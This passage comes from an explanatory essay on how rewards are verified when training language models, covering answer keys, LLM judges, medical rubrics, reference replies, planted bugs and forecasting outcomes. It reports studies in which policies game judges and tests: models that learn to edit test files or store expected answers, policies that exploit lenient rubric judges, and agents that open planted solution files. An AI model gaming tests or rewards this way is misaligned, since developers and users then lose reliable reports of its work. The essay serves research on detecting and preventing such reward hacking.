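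A mistake in an answer key usually affects one problem, while a flaw in how the judge compares answers can affect all of them, which may explain why so few of the reported collapses involve wrong keys. Other evidence supports this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing 10 percent of the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In another, lenient tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

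Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about larger models. In their experiment, an error counts as shared only if it is the same two-digit answer, and they planted the errors instead of letting the policy find them. A large language model could also share an error in a looser sense, such as by skipping the difficult case in many different programs.

### Bad habits learned before reinforcement learning

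A policy may already have the habit when reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The researchers kept a separate check that recalculated every answer from the original puzzle, although the setup has no secret to protect.

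When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. They then prepared the other six for reinforcement learning in a common way, by fine-tuning them on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes changed the test. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 examples were cheats.

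After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, cheating had risen sharply in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and it peaked at 80 to 90 percent of outputs. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, so the effect depends on the model. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that stored expected answers or used similar tricks rose from 3 to 38 percent.

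The separate check could have prevented this. When Khalifa and colleagues used it to remove the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, its best result. Telling the model not to change the test worked much less well. The strictest instruction stopped the cheating but also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero. In this case, using privileged information once to filter the training examples worked better than trying to control the model afterwards.

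### Training with and without the key

Results from Zhou and colleagues and from Wang suggest that when a judge has no answer key, a policy can also raise its reward by making wrong answers more convincing. With a key, persuasive working does not help an answer that differs from the reference, so the policy can get a wrong answer rewarded only by finding a flaw in how the judge compares the two.

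But a competent judge may not need the answer key. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics, using a judge with about 26 billion parameters that did not see the reference answers. The judge gave the probability that an answer was right, rather than a yes or no. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities in advance using 1,024 graded answers from other models. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 72.2 percent before training.

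| Source of reward | All problems, 100 steps | Hard problems only, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Judge without the key | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% | – |

The key made no difference on the full set of problems. It seemed to help a little on the hard ones, but the gap is small and could be due to chance. The judge was overconfident on the hard problems, giving an average reward of 0.28 when only 17 percent of the answers were right. The latent-solver model also predicts that a key is most useful on problems like these.

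These results provide little evidence about policies that are stronger than their judges. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and could probably solve most of the problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and each condition had only one run. They found no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge, so the runs could not show whether the answer key slows the decline that exploitation causes. Huang and colleagues' policy needed about 450 steps to exploit its judge, more than four times the length of Agnihotri and Kapoor's longest run.

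Longer training runs without an answer key often go wrong. In some studies, the policy answers each problem several times and is graded against its most common answer. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. An answer key would have prevented that decline because it does not change with the policy's answers.

An answer key does not appear to slow the decline in accuracy once the policy has found a flaw in how the judge compares answers with the key. Egashira and colleagues' checker had every correct answer, and the policy's accuracy still fell almost to zero. To measure the key's benefit properly, researchers would have to train a strong policy against the same judge with and without the key, for long enough that at least one run fails. Sutawika and colleagues trained with the same judge under both conditions,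 but they compared only the final policies, which had also learned from automatic rewards.

### Remedies

New problems help if the policy has memorised the answers to the old ones, but not if it exploits the way the judge compares its answer with the correct one, because the same trick will work on any problem.

The obvious remedy for flaws in the comparison is to repair the judge. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* study, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the researchers searched for meaningless strings that judges accepted and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight of the collapses they had seen on two datasets disappeared. But when they searched again, they found new strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9 and 31 percent of the time. A policy trained for longer might find some of these strings.

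Developers with limited time also have to choose which flaws to repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their multiplication judge that removed the same number of accepted errors. The first stopped the judge from accepting a wrong answer that had worked on every problem, and the second stopped it from accepting wrong answers that had each worked on only one. After training, the policy was right 98.7 percent of the time with the first repair and 90.9 percent with the second. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The two repaired judges would have received the same score on a test that only counts errors.

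A better judge could also check a sample of the outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why some outside check is necessary. Let p be the share of outputs that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a right answer, the policy's accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 60 percent while q rises from 10 to 30 percent, the reward rises by 10 points but accuracy falls from 45 to 42 percent.

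The developer sees p but not q. The judge gives the same verdicts whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same records. No monitor that relies only on those verdicts can distinguish the two cases. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about which answers are right. In practice, people have some knowledge that doesn't come from the judge, such as that an empty reply does not solve a problem.

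Moya and colleagues tested their remedy on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4 percent of the outputs, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The remedy was to audit some or all of the accepted outputs against the full correct answer and adjust each training step to make the errors found less likely. In theory, the adjustment would not slow the growth of the judge's overall acceptance rate, so correct answers should replace the errors. When the researchers audited every accepted output, 97.2 percent were correct, and when they audited a quarter, 95.2 percent were.

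This was a favourable test, because there was only one way to cheat and the audits were never wrong. The model had also learned to cheat from examples before reinforcement learning began, so even a small sample would have contained many cases of cheating. Egashira and colleagues found that a reliable check was less effective when they used it only on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step let the policy recover from errors that would otherwise have held it back, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

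Auditing a small sample may still be enough to detect a problem early. In the earlier calculation, the habit started in one output in 1,000 and its odds grew by a quarter each round. If the policy writes 256 outputs per round, a developer who audits a quarter of them can expect to find one example after about seven rounds, when the habit appears in only one output in 200. Auditing 2 percent would take about 17 rounds, and by then the habit would appear in about 5 percent of outputs. This assumes that the auditor recognises the habit as an error. Another language model may not, since judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

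## Rubrics and expert examples for open-ended work

Unlike a sum, a medical question about a rash can have many good answers, so there is no single right answer to check a reply against. But a doctor can list what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid, and a judge can use that list to grade any number of replies without asking the doctor again.

### How a rubric works

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scoring works. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge decides which criteria the reply meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the total of all the positive points in the rubric.

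Suppose a woman writes that the skin above her ankles is brown and itchy and that her legs swell by evening, and asks which cream to buy. An AI model replies that this sounds like venous dermatitis, a skin inflammation caused by poor circulation in the leg veins. It recommends a plain moisturiser and tight compression stockings, and tells her to see a doctor if the rash doesn't clear up. The rubric below is invented, but some of its criteria resemble HealthBench's for this condition.

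| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names venous dermatitis as a likely cause | 7 | Yes |
| Explains that other skin conditions can look similar | 4 | No |
| Advises seeing a doctor and explains why, for example because of the risk of an ulcer | 8 | No, it gives no reason |
| Uses language a layperson can understand | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends compression stockings without a check of the arteries | −6 | Yes |

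The reply scores (7 + 3 − 6)/22, or 0.18. If a careless judge accepts the third criterion because the reply contains the word "doctor", the score triples to 0.55.

The judge can apply the criterion about stockings without the medical knowledge that compression can be dangerous for someone with narrowed arteries. It only has to detect that the reply recommends stockings and mentions no check. Other criteria help much less. One HealthBench criterion is whether the reply contains information that conflicts with the best medical evidence. Applying it takes as much medical knowledge as judging without a rubric.

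A judge that knows medicine well could work out most of a rubric itself, so having the rubric mainly saves effort. The point values are harder to infer, because they record how much the doctor who wrote the rubric values a warning compared with a diagnosis, and another doctor might choose differently.

### How much weak judges gain

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained models on rubric scores and reported that rubrics brought small judges closer to human preferences. An expert can give the judge an example of a good reply instead of a list of criteria. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested this by having 11 open models pick the better of two replies and comparing their choices with human ones on five datasets. The reference replies came from GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges.

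| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A simple prompt | 72.3% |
| A more detailed prompt | 73.7% |
| A reference that the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with the same instructions | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's reference, with detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The judges gained 6.8 points in all, but only when the prompt explained how to use the reference. It told them to check each reply's facts against the reference and to mark down material that went beyond it. Without these detailed instructions, replacing a judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added less than a point.

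Part of the gain comes from the more detailed prompt rather than the reference. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 60.1 percent with the simple prompt to 72.3 percent with the detailed prompt alone, and to 77.5 percent with the reference as well. Llama-3.1-70B was right 85 percent of the time with the simple prompt, and the reference and detailed instructions together added less than one point. A reference summary misled the judge in Kumar and colleagues' test, but these judges did better with one. Their accuracy on a dataset of summaries written to specific instructions rose from 70.2 percent with the simple prompt to 74.5 percent with the reference and detailed instructions.

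The same researchers then trained two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on the models' own verdicts. Each model wrote five replies to each of 60,000 instructions, compared them using a reference reply from DeepSeek-V3, and learned to prefer the reply it judged best to the one it judged worst. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model scored 73.1 with references and 67.5 without, and the Qwen model scored 70.0 and 65.1. The references cost about $40 in total. The Qwen model benefited from them much less on creative tasks than on coding and mathematics.

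These models had little opportunity to exploit the judge because they wrote all the replies before this training began. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning has far more opportunity to do so.

### One set of rubrics, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues studied that situation by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges had the same rubrics, so any difference between the runs should come from how well the judges applied them. They ran the experiment once with medical questions and once with science questions. A language model generated the training rubrics, so the experiment tests how judges use written criteria rather than how well experts write them.

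A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also applied the rubrics. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

During training, the weak judge's scores rose steeply while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

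They also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with the physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training step | Score after training with the weak judge | Score after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25 percent of its gain, but their published scores give 19 percent. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then levelled off. Each condition was run only once, so chance could account for some of the difference, but larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

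The weak judge was still useful for a while. At its peak, the policy trained with it achieved three-quarters of the strong judge's best gain. But it is hard to know when to stop training, because the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the peak without a better judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write replies, and then calculate how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric:

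Δ = average per token of [log p(reply | question) − log p(reply | question, rubric)].

A value near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The same test shows why developers should keep rubrics secret. According to the panel, the untrained policy scored 0.25 on the medical rubrics when it could not see them and 0.75 when it could. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the policy could not see the rubrics. Many criteria state a fact that the reply should contain, so a policy that sees them can copy the answer.

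### How the judges went wrong

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the 53,447 wrongly accepted cases, the reply met only part of a criterion, for example by advising a visit to the doctor without giving a reason. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied or left out. In most of the rest, the reply covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

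Avoiding these errors takes careful reading more than medical knowledge. The grading instructions required judges to count a criterion as met only if the reply satisfied every part of it, but the judges still accepted partial answers. Developers might therefore reduce the errors by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones. In the invented example, the advice to see a doctor and the reason for it would earn separate points.

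Testing the judges on fixed replies would not have shown how much they would differ in training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well several models' grades matched those of medical and science experts on replies from older GPT-4 models, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails. The weak judge scored about 75, the strong judge 80, and the panel members between 79 and 81. The gap of about five points between the weak and strong judges corresponded to a sevenfold difference in wrongly accepted criteria during training.

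The panel agreed with the experts no better than the strong judge did, so it may sometimes have been wrong when it rejected something the strong judge had accepted. That makes the strong judge's remaining errors hard to count, but it can't explain why the weak judge's errors grew.

### What the rubrics left out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse reply. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical policy before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 86 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78 percent when they didn't.

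| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The trained policy's replies were nearly three times as long. About 90 percent of the points in the rubrics were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9 percent were for avoiding errors or other faults. Adding another paragraph could therefore earn points and would seldom lose any. Some rubrics had a criterion for containing no incorrect statements, but a reply could lose those points only once, so only the first error lowered the score. Before training, replies already failed nearly two-thirds of these criteria.

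The judges without rubrics still had some written criteria. Their instructions listed conciseness and relevance among the qualities to rate, and said that a long reply with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. That wording favoured the untrained policy. No doctors compared the replies, and patients might value completeness more than the panel did. But the drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse, and it appeared in all three models' ratings.

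The problem also complicates the HealthBench results. Training with the strong judge raised the policy's score by about half, but when the panel compared HealthBench replies without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained policy in 57 percent of the cases that had a winner. The physicians' rubrics give more weight to faults (22.5 percent), but they too mostly reward including things. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weaker evidence of better medical advice than it appears.

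### Judging research proposals

A doctor can explain most of what makes a reply about a rash good, but in other work experts have preferences they find much harder to put into words. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied such preferences with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

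The researchers had a written rubric, but it mostly defined its scores by comparison. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance.

Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 21 percent, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, which a more detailed rubric might have settled. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A rubric could settle those disagreements only if its author knew the result of the research.

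To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 relatively clear cases. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77 percent of the time, or 83 percent if they counted only pairs that the same person had scored.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The other 18 did not score significantly above chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

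Fable 5 reached its 60 percent with the researchers' rubric in its prompt. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving the rubric out and adding examples, which included the proposals for 30 other questions and the researchers' scores and comments on them. The averages in the last row come from the published results for each model.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
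| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The extra information helped on average, but even with both kinds the typical model was only slightly better than chance. Kimi K3's 66 percent is the best of 76 results, so luck probably contributed. Models given examples often explained their choices with crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, so they had apparently learned something about the graders but not what makes a proposal good.

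Showing the models the question that each proposal was written for made them less accurate when both proposals answered the same question. The rubric they were given told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still based 42 percent of their choices between such proposals on how well they answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

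A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which the schedule confirms. The commenter also said that the models wrote little and could not search the web. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often, and the models might have found earlier work that makes a proposal redundant. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 percent at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the other models.

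### Comparing with a professional's work

Experts who can't list their criteria in advance can still judge whether a finished piece of work is good enough. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) relies on this kind of judgment. AI agents attempt freelance projects that a client has already paid a professional to do, and people decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

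The graders use the professional's work as a kind of reference answer, but only to set a standard of quality. A logo can look nothing like the professional's and still be as good. The graders can also object to a fault that nobody foresaw, such as lettering that becomes unreadable at small sizes.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and people there graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. High benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee that an employer would accept a model's work.

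Human grading is expensive. For *TASTE*, researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 usable pairs. Models can now take that test any number of times without more human grading, because they only choose between two existing proposals. But when a model produces the work itself, people have to examine every result, so the expense recurs with each new model.

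Having people grade every reply is not feasible during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 replies to each question on every pass, or about a million replies per run. Grading them at five minutes each would take more than 80,000 hours, or over 40 years of full-time work. People could grade a small sample to check the judge, but a model would have to supply nearly all the rewards.

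### Whether experts can write down enough

The case for rubrics is that most paid work is more like medical advice than choosing a research project. Firms already train new staff with checklists, style guides and examples of past work, and the same kinds of task recur. Researchers have written rubrics for law, finance and consulting as well as medicine. A rubric can also start incomplete, because its author can add a criterion whenever somebody notices a new fault.

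The opposing view is that the most important qualities of open-ended work are the ones nobody thought to list. A client may discover what a report is missing only after reading it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression and doesn't show that training on rubrics caused the problem, but incomplete rubrics would produce this kind of failure.

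Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this view less than they seem to, because padding and factual errors are foreseeable faults. The instructions for the judges without rubrics mentioned both, and a better rubric could have given them more weight. *TASTE* is stronger evidence, because its experts disagreed even though they all used the same rubric. Yet when researchers were strongly confident, their agreement with others rose from 59 to 68 percent after discussion. Experts can apparently explain more of their reasons when they argue about a particular proposal than when they write general rules, so a rubric based on such arguments might capture more than one written in advance.

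The disagreement is largely about what happens after someone corrects a rubric. If the policy then improves, experts can keep revising the rubric until few serious faults remain, but if the policy exploits a new fault after each correction, the rubric will always be out of date. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criteria, adding penalties and updating rubrics during training, but they haven't tested whether these changes would make judges without the rubric prefer the trained policy.

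## Creating hidden knowledge where no answer key exists

A rubric contains only what an expert thought to write down, and many tasks have neither a rubric nor an answer key. For some of these tasks, a developer can still create information that the judge has and the policy lacks. The developer can hide part of a document from the policy, plant a fault and record where it is, or wait for events to show who was right.

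### Hiding the document

Web pages and textbooks are full of facts and worked results, but few come with questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns such text into tests by giving one language model two jobs. As the question writer, the model reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As the solver, it sees only the question and tries to answer it. A simple program checks whether the two answers match.

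The same model writes and solves the problems, so there is no capability gap, and the writer's only advantage is the passage. One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the writer asked for the Moon's diameter, which a solver has to recall. Later it described another planet, whose moon is the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million kilometres, which is the distance to the Sun given in the passage. The writer had started with the answer and looked for a question that led to it, which is often easier than solving the problem.

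It can still make a mistake, and the procedure checks only that a question has the right format. The writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If a share p of the solver's eight attempts match the answer, the writer earns

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The writer's reward is 1 when four of the solver's eight attempts match the answer, 0.37 when one does, and 0.04 when all or none do, so the writer learns to ask questions of medium difficulty. But a solver that guesses blindly among four options will match about two times in eight, which gives the writer a reward of 0.82. A question with an arbitrary answer can therefore be rewarded nearly as well as a good one.

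Training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9 percent. Only part of this gain came from the hidden passages. In a separate comparison, the method scored 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 percent without them. Documents may matter more in longer training. Liu and colleagues report that in R-Zero, an earlier system without documents, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 79 to 63 percent after a few rounds.

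A program compares the answers, so they have to be multiple-choice options, numbers, mathematical expressions or short strings, which excludes most writing, design and planning. Hiding the last section of a report and asking a model to write it would not help much, because the original is only one of many acceptable versions and could mislead a judge, as a reference summary can. The hidden part must also follow from what the solver sees or already knows, or the test will reward lucky guesses. If the document is public, the solver may remember it from training.

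### Planting bugs in code

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. The training relied on people to rank reviews, but they could not easily tell whether a review had missed something important or whether an obscure complaint was justified. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore had contractors first insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The same contractors then ranked reviews of the altered code, knowing at least one thing that a good review should mention. To keep the bugs hard to catch, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing AI reviewer missed each one at least once in three attempts.

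The contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a bug. Reviewers trained only on unaltered code did much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining to catch as many inserted bugs. Some of that advantage comes from general practice at reviewing rather than from the hidden bugs.

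Some of the skill carried over to natural bugs. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. However, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A person had already noticed the natural bugs in this test, so the result is weak evidence about errors that people miss, for which an AI reviewer would be most useful. When contractors had to pick the correct solution from a pair for difficult programming contest problems, reviews from an early version of the model gave them no significant help.

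The difference between planted and natural bugs also matters to a developer who wants to know how many bugs a judge has missed. Suppose the developer plants 100 bugs in a large program, and the judge finds 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50, and 10 remain. If the judge finds only 40 percent of natural bugs, there were 100, and 60 remain. The developer cannot tell from the planted bugs which is true.

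### Planting a shortcut

Designers can also plant an opportunity to cheat. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues put shortcuts into 21 text games and had the software record whether a model took them. In Wordle, for example, a file on a simulated computer contained the secret word, and opening it counted as a hack. Other games had a bug the model could exploit, or files that let it read or change its opponent's instructions.

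In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method to 89 programming and other command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They gave each task an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and installed a program to log every access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions. Of the 2,225 runs, 2,183 finished, and the agents used the planted files in 359 of these, or 16.4 percent. The last column of the table combines the results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

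| Extra instruction to the agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other four agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 33% |
| Avoid any vulnerability to hacking | 60% | 18% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 52% | 4% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 7% | 1% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 16% | 1% |

The second row is probably the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. Four of the agents used the files about half as often with this instruction as with none, while Gemini used them more.

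The log shows whether an agent opened the files, so no judge has to decide that. Whether opening them was cheating is less clear. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't tell agents to keep out. In one run without extra instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its solution to them, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This run is counted as a hack, although the agent hid nothing from the user. The log also doesn't capture cheating that uses opportunities the designers didn't plant. Roth and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound on hacking, but that holds only if every use of the files counts as a hack.

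The results seem to measure how willing a model is to take a particular planted shortcut, and they do not predict its behaviour elsewhere very well. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more often than the other three agents in the last column, but it cheated the least of the four on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the written task. Each of the four cheated on at least 78 percent of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on no more than 2 percent of the EvilGenie problems. In the games, an earlier GLM model read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10 percent.

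A model might also recognise that the files were planted. In the excerpts that Roth and colleagues published from the August runs, several agents identify the files as solutions or tests, but none calls them a trap. After being warned about vulnerabilities, Gemini considered whether using the solution would be a hack and decided that it was legitimate. An agent that did suspect a trap might leave the files alone but still exploit an accidental leak, and the benchmark would record that agent as honest.

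This problem would probably get worse if developers penalised agents in training for taking planted shortcuts, because an agent could learn to avoid only the ones that look planted. McAleese and colleagues checked for a similar weakness by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. Planted shortcuts that fool current models may therefore not fool later ones.

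### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody can leak the result of next month's election to a forecaster, because it doesn't exist yet. After the election, even a weak judge can look up the result and grade the forecast. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

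Outcomes can rank forecasters who are better than any available judge. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put 99 questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A typical question in the bots' tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. On a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records.

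These results apply mainly to the near future, since all the spring questions were settled by May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what the Metaculus results can show. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells its superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

Outcomes can also serve as rewards. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B news published before a certain date and had it forecast events over the following days or weeks. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read later news to establish what had happened, a task that requires good reading comprehension but no skill at forecasting. After training on 5,120 questions, Qwen's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50 percent, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211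 without this training.

The researchers work for a company that generates such training data, but others have had similar results. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) found that training on real outcomes raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percent compared with training on random ones, so the gain did not come only from practice with the format. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that could search the web. It scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256), at about a twentieth of the cost.

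### How the future leaks into the past

All three studies trained models on events that had already happened. This avoids waiting for the outcomes, but the answers are already known and can leak. The same is true of backtests, in which researchers give a model only information from before some past date and test it on what happened next.

Web search is one source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages relevant to 393 past questions, using its date filter to exclude anything newer than the question. For 41 percent of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One question, asked in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned an article from 2016. The leak was in a list of related stories beside the text, which mentioned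 a launch in December 2023.

On 93 questions for which some page revealed the answer, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strong evidence. Careful filtering helps but may not be enough. *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37 percent of search results still contained later facts after filtering. If these leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 search results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one.

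The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster can infer from a 2025 grading date that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not be graded yet. One training question can reveal the answer to another too, as when a question about who won an election comes before one about who will win the primaries.

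A model may also have read about the outcome during its original training, and even a vague memory of it can distort the score. Suppose the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would otherwise have given to the true outcome. The error is then multiplied by 1 − w, and the Brier score by (1 − w)². A memory that moves the forecast halfway therefore cuts the Brier score by 75 percent.

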